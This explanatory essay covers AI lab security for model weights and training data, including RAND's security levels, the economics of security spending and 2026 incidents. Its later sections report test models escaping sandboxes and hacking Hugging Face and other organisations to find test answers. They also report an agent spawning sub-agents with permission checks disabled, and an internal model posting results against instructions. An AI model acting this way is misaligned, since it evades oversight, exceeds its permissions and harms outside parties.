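# How security practices for AI model weights and training data become routine in AI labs

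## What is protected, and when a practice counts as routine

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence models of their day; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. Training such a model takes vast computing clusters, specialist staff and enormous collections of text, code and images. The trained model is a set of files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model, and the company cannot recall the copy. Leaked training data cannot be recalled either. Security therefore has to prevent theft and leaks, and much of it depends on what researchers and engineers do every day, such as where they save a file, whose approval they get before they open it, and which machine they use.

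Since 2023, several labs have published rules for protecting model weights and training data, but outsiders see far more of the rules than of what staff routinely do. To judge how closely practice matches the rules, readers need to know what the labs are protecting, from whom, and what would count as evidence that staff follow the rules.

### Weights, checkpoints, training data and know-how

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, ranked them above every other asset because they combine all the costly inputs to a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of the model before training.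 RAND put the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Stolen weights also come without the external safeguards that a company adds to its product. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a document that Anthropic published that month, two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 is sold to the public with a broader set of classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available only to invited users. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's.

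A lab always has more than one copy of a model's weights. During training, the cluster saves checkpoints so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work. Evaluators load checkpoints to test them, and engineers train variants from them. Once a model is on sale, every group of servers that handles customer requests holds the full weights in memory, often in data centres that belong to a cloud company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay of mid-2026, lists other versions that labs use only internally: "helpful-only" models without built-in refusals, which staff use in safety tests; "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour; and models given extra training, for example on biological data, to show how much harm someone could do by misusing them. A rule that covers only the released model misses these versions, though some would be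 more dangerous in a thief's hands than anything the company sells. The essay also warns that some may never go through an evaluation.

Many people work with a model, but few need to read its weights. RAND observed that most uses can run through an interface that returns answers without handing over the file. In spring 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. Nobody took weights, and Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, which it could not have done with a copied file.

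Training data is the text, code, images, human feedback and task environments that a model learns from. It sits in the lab's own storage, in the pipelines that clean and filter it, and with outside suppliers; the human-feedback vendors in Anthropic's August report employed roughly 50,000 people. RAND thought data harder to secure than weights because labs scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from aggregators, and so do not have sole control of it. Stealing the data that only the lab holds would help a thief build a rival model faster. A saboteur could change a model by altering its training data, perhaps without anyone noticing until much later. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists eight sabotage routes that Anthropic considers. One is poisoning the training data of future models, where the suspected saboteur is an AI model working inside the company.

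Algorithmic insights, the know-how for building and training models, are held in code, in documents and in people's heads. Model weights run to terabytes, so transferring them takes time and shows up on the network, but know-how can be stolen without a transfer that large. RAND noted that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to carry out in their head, and that far more staff have to know it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology.

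### RAND's five levels

Before 2024, labs, governments and outside researchers had no common way to describe how secure a lab was. RAND developed one by starting with the ways a lab could be attacked. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, 6 government security specialists and 2 experts on insider threats. With their help, it compiled a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from simple tricks on employees to military seizure of a site. RAND included a vector if it found a real case of someone using it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

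RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each vector. An amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the best-resourced state might have more than an 80 per cent chance. These numbers are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, so the estimates are more useful for ranking dangers than for measuring them. RAND defined each security level (SL) by the class of attacker it should stop.

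| Level | Strongest attacker that the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with small budgets |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions, in their top-priority operations |

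RAND's security levels cover theft, copying and mimicry of weights, but not sabotage or training data. RAND offered the levels as guidelines and warned against treating them as a compliance regime, although it has since specified SL3 as 262 separate controls.

RAND recommended that labs act immediately to gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, and harden the interfaces through which staff and customers use a model. It also recommended that they run programmes against insider threats and hire outsiders to attack their defences. Its other recommendations were several layers of defence, in case one fails, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a processor works on it. In May 2024 RAND judged that none of these measures was widely used and that all were feasible within a year.

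That picture is out of date. In 2025 Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* described two-party authorisation for access to weights, allowlisting (a machine runs only software that the company has approved) and preliminary egress limits as already in place. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own safeguard standard and is similar to RAND's SL3 mostly in name. By mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. Anthropic's allowlisting is an SL4 measure, but its egress limits are enforced in the network, while SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. The essay found less public detail about OpenAI. At least one lab therefore says it now has some of the measures that RAND called feasible but rare.

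### Four steps from a sentence to a habit

A policy is a written statement of what staff must do. A control is a specific technical, physical or procedural safeguard that carries out part of a policy. Practice is what staff actually do, whether or not a policy requires it. A practice has become a routine norm when staff follow it by default, expect it of one another, and continue it when no one is checking.

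A practice can go from policy to norm in four steps, which are stated, installed, followed and self-sustaining. These steps are a way to sort evidence, not a measured scale, and a team may well have the habit before anyone writes the rule. One rule that any lab would want is that nobody keeps model weights on personal or unapproved storage.

The rule counts as stated when a new employee can find a dated text that settles whether the rule covers unclear cases, such as a half-trained checkpoint, a compressed copy, or a variant that someone trained for one experiment and forgot. The text should also name the approved storage and the person who grants exceptions. In October 2024, Anthropic (2023) published a list of relevant planned safeguards on the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The list included research tools that work without direct access to weights, and temporary access with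 a colleague's approval in place of standing access. Anthropic called the list non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

A practice is installed when violating it is hard or at least sets off an alert. Anyone with authority can run a repeatable test of this by putting a dummy checkpoint on a research machine, trying to copy it to a private cloud account, and seeing whether the transfer fails or an alarm reaches the security team. Restrictions on where cloud storage may be located, which Anthropic lists among its controls in the August report, are in this category.

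To measure whether people follow the practice, a lab would regularly search its systems and devices for weight files outside approved storage, and count the finds and exceptions for each team, including teams close to a launch. The count is necessary because every control has gaps, and people usually have honest reasons for using those gaps. For example, an engineer may want to debug on a faster machine, or a team may keep a temporary storage folder after the project that needed it has ended.

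The last step is visible only when enforcement lapses. For example, when the approved storage goes down for a day, researchers wait or ask for an alternative instead of using their own drives. Colleagues object to a shortcut, someone reports a copy they made by mistake, or a new team sets up approved storage before its first training run without a reminder. Such evidence is scarce because when a good control stops anyone from copying a file, no one learns whether people would have refrained on their own. A lab may accept this for weights, since their size and the lab's tooling do much to prevent copying. But there is no transfer to block when an idea is in an engineer's head, so protecting it depends almost entirely on the norm.

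### Pressures towards the same rules, and the gap behind them

Competing AI labs publish similar lists of safeguards. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field come to look alike through coercion, professional norms and imitation.

Coercion comes from the state and from other organisations whose money or goodwill a firm needs. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* suggested that many AI security measures could begin as voluntary arrangements, which governments might later mandate through procurement or regulation. Professional norms spread through people who share training and a network, as security engineers do. The labs have also built their own forum, which Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes as an industry-funded body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft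 and OpenAI share information on threats and develop common practices. When organisations are unsure what works, they imitate those that seem to be doing well. Anthropic said it was following other security-conscious organisations in using two-party authorisation and allowlisting, and in its Frontier Safety Roadmap it hopes that other AI developers will take inspiration from its goals.

DiMaggio and Powell added that organisations can converge on a practice without any evidence that it makes them better at their work. The matching lists of controls at six companies show that the pressures to converge are operating, but not whether the controls would stop a thief.

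John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them and see organisations that have them as legitimate. When a rule gets in the way of the work, the organisation keeps it officially but lets staff carry on as before and avoids inspecting too closely. Sociologists call this decoupling. On the ladder above, a decoupled rule is stated, and perhaps installed with generous exceptions, but not followed.

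Theory suggests that AI labs' security practices may fall short of their written policies, because labs write for regulators, customers and the public, their controls slow down research, and few outsiders can look inside. This doesn't prove that any lab's practices do fall short, but critics have made the charge in particular cases. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the company's practice matches its written standard, which promises protection against most attempts at theft by attackers including organised criminals, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. Outsiders can do little to settle the dispute because the evidence is inside the company.

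### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Neither Daily Sabah nor ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) names the assessors or describes a method, so the rating is best treated as a well-placed leak. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying they were "not even fully" at SL3. OpenAI replied that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection.

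Anthropic's August report covers events up to 15 July 2026. In an appendix on weight security, Anthropic says the ASL-3 protections should stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of previously unknown flaws. According to rud.is, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the higher bar of stopping those attackers.

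Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3's scope. An amended footnote then excluded all sophisticated insiders, state-backed or not. Since RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, a lab could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which would be consistent with the leaked rating. Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry as a whole than it has achieved itself. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its 2026 policy names SL4 and asks for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

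The August appendix lists ten controls:

- egress limits
- two-party approval for access to weights
- allowlisting of software
- hardware security keys
- authorisation of devices
- restrictions on where cloud storage may sit
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
- separation of networks
- central monitoring for anomalies
- refusal of privileged operations from unapproved locations

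This is good but incomplete evidence for the second step of the ladder. Anthropic redacted the caveats it attached to six of the ten items, and readers cannot tell which six have them. Confidential computing, one of RAND's priorities, is not on the list, but Anthropic may still use it.

Anthropic also expects the task to get harder, for three reasons. New computing capacity comes online with providers whose security is uneven. Attackers gain from better models faster than defenders do. And as the company restricts other ways of getting at its models' abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

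The most informative part of the report is its account of incidents, which bear on the third step, whether people and software follow the rules. In one incident, an employee gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) an open-ended job on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The problem was discovered only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

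Another lapse lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, some 133 million exchanges in the human-feedback vendors' traffic ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. A later review of retained transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. These classifiers don't protect weights, but the lapse shows that a control can be written into policy and code and still be switched off, with no record of what it missed. Neither case needs Meyer and Rowan's explanation, because a forgotten instruction and a badly designed switch were enough to cause the lapses without anyone trying to keep up appearances.

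Nearly all of this is Anthropic's own account, though a company that wanted only to look good would have left much of it out. Outside checks were limited. Early in 2026, a staff member of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers, could have asked for an external review of the whole report but, thezvi notes, had not done so.

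In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though without matching physical security, and it planned to run some models in isolated systems soon. It aims to complete a strong majority of a longer list of improvements by July 2027. In December a spokesperson said the company had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened limits on the computers used for development, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the Financial Times story. Rosen's list of what the labs still need includes cutting systems off from outside networks, stricter control of suppliers and less access for employees. She expects those measures to slow model development.

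## Why labs leave security undone, and what incidents change

A lab can know how to protect its weights and still have sound business reasons to leave part of the work undone. Security costs money and slows research, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on people who neither own the lab nor buy from it. Economists have a standard way to estimate how much security a firm will provide out of self-interest. It explains a good deal about how AI labs behave, including why one public incident can get managers to act after they have set aside years of staff warnings.

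### How much security pays for itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm that must decide how much more to spend on protecting one set of information. The model has four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more.
- L, the potential loss, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attempts one.
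- z is the additional spending on security.
- S(z,v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers S by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum brings S to zero. One simple function that behaves this way is

S(z,v) = v/(αz + 1)

where α measures how productive the spending is. The firm gains the reduction in its expected loss and pays z, so its net benefit is

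[v − v/(αz + 1)] × L − z

It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives vαL/(αz + 1)² = 1, and therefore

z* = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

If vαL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the firm should spend nothing further.

The figures in this example are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. Suppose a theft would cost a lab 10,000 and there is an even chance that someone attempts one, so L is 5,000. One attempt in five would succeed (v = 0.2), and the first 100 of new spending would halve that probability (α = 0.01). Then vαL is 10, its square root is 3.16, and the best amount to spend is about 216, which lowers the probability that an attempt succeeds to 6.3 per cent.

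So far L covers only the lab's own loss. If including harm to everyone else raises L to 50,000, then vαL is 100, the best spending is 900 and the remaining probability is 2 per cent.

| Invented example, in millions of dollars | Lab counts only its own loss | Lab counts all harm |
|---|---|---|
| Potential loss L | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Best spending z* | 216 | 900 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 6.3% | 2% |
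| Expected loss to the lab | 316 | 100 |
| Expected loss to everyone, lab included | 3,162 | 1,000 |

Stopping at 216 makes sense for the lab, because going on to 900 would cost it another 684 and lower its own expected loss by only 216. Outsiders would gain about 1,946 from the extra spending, but they don't pay the lab for it. Economists call uncompensated harm to outsiders an externality. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a later version of the model that adds this harm to the private loss in the same way.

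Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's security levels, gives an example of an externality from AI in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A foreign adversary could plant a hidden weakness in a company's model for use in a future war. The weakness wouldn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company would have little commercial reason to look for it.

### Where the model fits AI labs badly

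Gordon and Loeb limited their model to a single period, a single threat and losses that are not catastrophic. They explicitly excluded national assets because a decision-maker facing a ruinous loss would pay extra to avoid the risk. Frontier model weights might well be such an asset. The model also includes no method for estimating vulnerability (v) or potential loss (L), and both are guesses for frontier weights because no theft of them is publicly known.

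Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that the probability of an attempted attack stays fixed whatever the firm does, but spies choose their targets and adapt to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets the attacker make choices too, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's figure. The best level of spending also jumps at certain levels of initial vulnerability, so a small error in estimating that vulnerability could lead to a large error in the budget.

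Managers sometimes use the model to set a spending ceiling, which calls for caution. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of functions, the best spending never exceeds about 37 per cent of vL, the expected loss without new spending. The function above has a ceiling of 25 per cent, and the lab in the example spends 22. But Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that 37 per cent is not a universal limit by constructing a case that needs up to 50 per cent.

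The model also assumes that a lab can add protection gradually as it spends more. Some protections for weights instead require a single large investment, and spending part of the money doesn't buy a proportional part of the protection. Nevo estimates that full-scale data centres secure enough for SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he believes that no existing facility could defend frontier systems against the most capable states while making full use of them.

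One of Gordon and Loeb's less familiar results may matter more to AI labs than the ceiling. With their second family of functions, S = v^(αz+1), a firm should spend nothing on protecting information that is already very hard to contain. Their example is a company's plan to sell a division, which can leak through so many people that monitoring them all costs more than it saves. Algorithmic insights are somewhat similar, because so many staff have to know them. A lab that counts only its own losses could correctly conclude that it should protect the weights and largely give up on protecting the insights. The conclusion would change if the lab also counted what a foreign programme could do with those insights.

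### Rivals, friction and an open culture

Competition gives each lab even less reason to invest in security. A lab that adds a month of security work to each model loses a month of sales, attention and recruitment to rivals that don't. If all the labs add the month, their relative positions don't change much. Each lab might therefore accept a rule that binds everyone but still refuse to go first. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom and lists it alongside externalities as a reason the market will not provide enough security.

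Some people inside the labs describe the same problem. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. In July more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed an open letter on slowing the automation of AI research. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the signers acknowledge that competitive pressure makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. The letter is about the speed of research in general, but security work that delays a release faces the same pressure.

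The calculation should also count the money a lab loses when security slows research. Suppose that in the invented example, each million spent on security also loses the lab a million this way. The lab then stops spending when its last million saves two million. Its best level of spending falls from 216 million to 124 million, and the probability that an attempt succeeds rises from 6.3 to 8.9 per cent. Security staff can therefore get the same management to approve more protection by making controls less disruptive, even if the controls' price stays the same.

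Security inconveniences researchers in small ways throughout the day. OpenAI, for example, has kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single store for many projects. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that a monorepo lets engineers work easily across the whole codebase but does not isolate projects from one another as separate stores would. Splitting it would protect sensitive projects, but engineers would have to ask for access they now have.

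Laptops involve a similar trade-off. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, spoke to insiders at several leading labs for an inquiry coordinated with the State Department. Its chief executive told The Washington Times (2024) about staff who worked on their laptops at a nearby Starbucks. The firm named no labs and gave no counts, so the anecdote shows that the habit existed somewhere in 2024 but not how common it was.

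Openness also helps labs recruit. Machine learning developed in universities, where researchers discuss unfinished work freely. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff and to encourage the chance conversations that lead to breakthroughs. Limiting each person's access to the projects they need for their work makes both harder. It also requires senior researchers to give up a professional norm that most of them learned before they joined.

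### Years of staff warnings at OpenAI

The fullest public account of these pressures inside a lab is about OpenAI. In November 2026, Reuters published an investigation, carried by NDTV, based on five people familiar with the company's practices. It reported that some staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They believed outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information relatively easily.

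They complained that anyone with access to the monorepo, the single repository holding the company's code, could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to that person's work. The monorepo's density may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. Employees had also worried about research documents on GitHub and in Slack, the company's messaging platform.

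The other complaint, made by three people, is that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed internal tools such as its sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems. A sandbox that was safe at first could therefore become unsafe through a series of reasonable edits.

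OpenAI disputes the conclusion and some of the details. It says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain the model weights or all of its code. It also says it has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews internal tools regularly. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show that the programme is working.

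The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The sources are unnamed and may describe the internal argument unfairly because they lost it. But the company's answer mostly describes its current practices, while the complaints go back as far as 2022. If the weights have always been stored outside the monorepo, the monorepo mainly put algorithmic insights at risk, and the Gordon-Loeb calculation gives a lab less reason to protect those than any other asset. The complaint about unreviewed sandboxes proved serious in July 2026.

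New York Times journalists Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported a similar pattern in written messages in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before July, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

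### Do labs already have reason enough?

Defenders of the labs can argue that a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model already has enough reason to guard it. Nevo, who wants government to step in, agrees that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. The worked example partly supports this argument, since the lab cuts the probability of a successful theft by about two thirds purely out of self-interest. Anthropic also introduced two-party authorisation and egress limits before any law required them, as one would expect of a firm with something valuable to lose.

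The incentive, however, depends on how well the lab estimates the danger. A Gladstone AI officer told The Washington Times about an insider's account of a conversation with a security official at one lab. The official was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. But a spy service has good reason to use a stolen model secretly, so its absence from public rankings is weak evidence that no theft occurred. The story is third-hand and more than two years old. Still, the mistake is easy to make, because stealing weights leaves the lab's copy in place and doesn't disrupt its business.

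A different argument is that theft is possible but probably wouldn't matter much. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were about four months behind the best closed models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar judgement about hacking skills, describing some open-weight models as only a few months behind the frontier. By this argument, a lab has little reason to slow its research to protect its weights if a rival can download an equivalent model within months.

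In Gordon and Loeb's terms, this argument is that L is small. Cutting L from 5,000 to 1,000 in the invented example lowers the best spending from 216 to 41, and one attempt in seven still succeeds. If L is 500, the lab should add no spending. For an older model that open-weight developers have already matched, a lab probably does gain little from the most expensive protections. The lack of safeguards on stolen weights also matters less in that case, because users can already remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

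A thief who took an unreleased model would gain more than the four-month lag between public releases, because that lag leaves out the time the model has already spent in use inside the lab. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model made headlines for its mathematics in May 2026. It was still internal in late July, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

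Four months can also matter a great deal to defenders. In 2026 OpenAI released some of its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders at first, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. Defenders would lose that head start if someone stole the weights on the first day. The value of a few months therefore depends on how people would use them, and an average across all capabilities doesn't show the cases where they matter most.

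The size of the lag also depends partly on security. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If the accusations are right, the gap is small partly because the leading labs failed to keep material to themselves. Locking up the weights would not stop distillation, which needs only the model's answers. But if a lab cites the small gap as a reason to relax about security, its own leaks may have helped make the gap small.

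The open-weight argument also does not apply to sabotage or to private information in training data. It justifies spending less to protect models that the rest of the field has caught up with, but not leaving the current internal model accessible to much of the staff.

### How an incident changes the calculation

An incident changes a lab's behaviour partly by correcting its beliefs. Suppose that in the invented example managers think v is 5 per cent when it is really 20. They spend 58 instead of 216, which leaves an attempt with a 12.6 per cent chance of success, twice what they would choose if they knew the truth. After a break-in reveals the error, the larger budget that had looked extravagant becomes the obvious choice. News of more frequent attacks also increases the budget, by raising L.

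Publicity also brings a lab's own loss from a security failure closer to the total loss to everyone affected, even without a change in the law. When the failure publicly harms another company, the lab faces angry customers, investigations and questions from politicians.

The incident shifts authority inside the company. Before it, a security officer who wants to delay a training run has to prove that something might go wrong, and a research lead can point to the release date. Afterwards, the research lead has to explain why the run is safe, and security work that had waited for months gets engineers and computing power. But this advantage depends on people remembering the incident. As months pass without another, managers may lower their estimate of the risk again, while they still face the same pressure from competitors and release dates.

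Some kinds of change should survive this fading better than others. A repaired flaw stays repaired until someone rewrites the code around it, and a network that blocks outgoing traffic by default keeps doing so with little further effort. But reviews take staff time every week, and somebody has to defend that time at each planning round.

Incidents also lead labs to focus on conspicuous failures, and a competent thief tries to go undetected. After a public scandal, a lab could be well defended against a repeat of it but no better at noticing someone slowly copying its weights.

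### From the 2023 intrusion to the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's history is a rough test of these ideas. The hacker who got into its messaging system in 2023 took details of GPT-4. OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. That limits the damage, but it also means those channels contained details worth taking. Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, gave some board members a memo warning of Chinese infiltration.

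OpenAI made security changes after the intrusion, but it is hard to tell whether the intrusion led to them. Dane Stuckey joined as chief information security officer in October 2024. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), published in March, described security measures built into the company's infrastructure and models. It also described an expanded grant programme for outside cybersecurity research, which had funded 28 projects over two years. Such grants are useful, but they don't limit which documents OpenAI's engineers can open.

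OpenAI's internal messaging was still exposed three years after the 2023 intruder reached the same kind of system. In July 2026 outside security researchers broke into OpenAI, and one of them told the New York Times that he could have used the access to read employees' Slack messages. Either OpenAI's tightening of security had not reached the messaging platform or it had not lasted. The evidence on the other data stores is weaker, because OpenAI has not said when it restricted access to its sensitive work.

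That same month OpenAI's own models caused a far larger incident. The company was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their guardrails removed, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. According to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report from August, the testers had deliberately made some of the tasks impossible. The models used weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. They did all this without being told to, using previously unknown flaws and login credentials that had leaked online.

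Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly named the culprit. The Center for AI Safety reports that the models had been loose for several days before OpenAI realised, and that they also hacked other companies. The known damage at Hugging Face was limited to some data and a few accounts.

Nobody stole weights in the incident, but it is directly relevant to weight security because a thief would also need a way out of the research network. An environment that lets a test model reach the internet unnoticed could let the weights leave by the same route, although a file that large should be easier to spot. Staff had warned of a similar problem, poorly monitored tests in sandboxes that nobody regularly reviewed. Executives had heard the warning but did not change the release dates until after the attack.

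### Pauses, reassigned engineers and sprints

OpenAI's response closely fits the expected pattern of budget and authority. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. He has since taken charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. His position matters because an executive who controls engineers can reassign them, while a security chief would usually have to ask. India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws*, which describes the staff as product engineers, says they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to reproduce reported flaws in controlled settings and write fixes.

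OpenAI also paused training of its powerful models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It cut research environments off from the internet more thoroughly and extended its monitoring of what the most capable models do. Profile gives OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring needs an additional 20 per cent or so of the computing power used by the models it watches. Few companies would give up that much of their scarcest resource because of a memo. Every run will need this extra computing power, which also makes the monitoring an obvious thing to cut once memories of July fade.

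By October the monitoring covered all frontier reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward), all evaluations and internal use of Codex. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a test in which OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the designers already knew what they were looking for.

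A live case in September is more informative. During training, a model exploited an error in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, and reached the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The company had taken days to notice the July incident. Detection had improved in two months, but the barrier meant to keep models off the internet had failed again. Frenkel and colleagues add that a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access, undetected at the time.

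OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models a second time and said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own researchers' security concerns. That it stopped twice in two months, with a public share offering in prospect, is evidence that competition does not always prevent a lab from slowing down. Earlier in the year, it had also withdrawn an internal model that posted benchmark results on the public internet against instructions. Transformer notes that no law required the withdrawal, and that an OpenAI employee described it as a sacrifice of internal speed. The model later returned to internal use with better safeguards, but OpenAI seems to have waited at least ten weeks before telling the public about the incident.

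Anthropic re-examined its own tests after its competitor's incident. It found that several Claude models had left supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations, in one case as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission and had uploaded malicious code to a software repository. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed at the time. An incident at one lab can therefore correct beliefs at another, provided that staff there re-examine their past tests. Anthropic's delay of a training run and its transfers of staff to security work became public in December. Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems.

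On 2 November OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint" with the security firm Cathedral Systems, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. It made the announcement after Reuters had asked it to comment on the news agency's investigation. OpenAI may have already planned the sprint, but the timing is consistent with the idea that public attention determines how quickly labs improve security. OpenAI also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws, to a maximum of $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). In September it had paid $500 for a report of a flaw that exposed users' private chat logs, an amount the researcher who reported it thought low for such a severe flaw.

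It is hard to judge after less than six months whether any of this has lasted. The best sign is the monitoring, which OpenAI had widened by October and which runs whether or not staff remember what happened in July. The sprints are weaker evidence because they are temporary by design, and OpenAI has not said how many of the reassigned engineers stayed on security work or whether teams now review their changes to sandboxes before using them. India TV reports that the company plans to publish an account of how it organised the first exercise. Quarterly figures on unreviewed changes would be better evidence of habits than that account.

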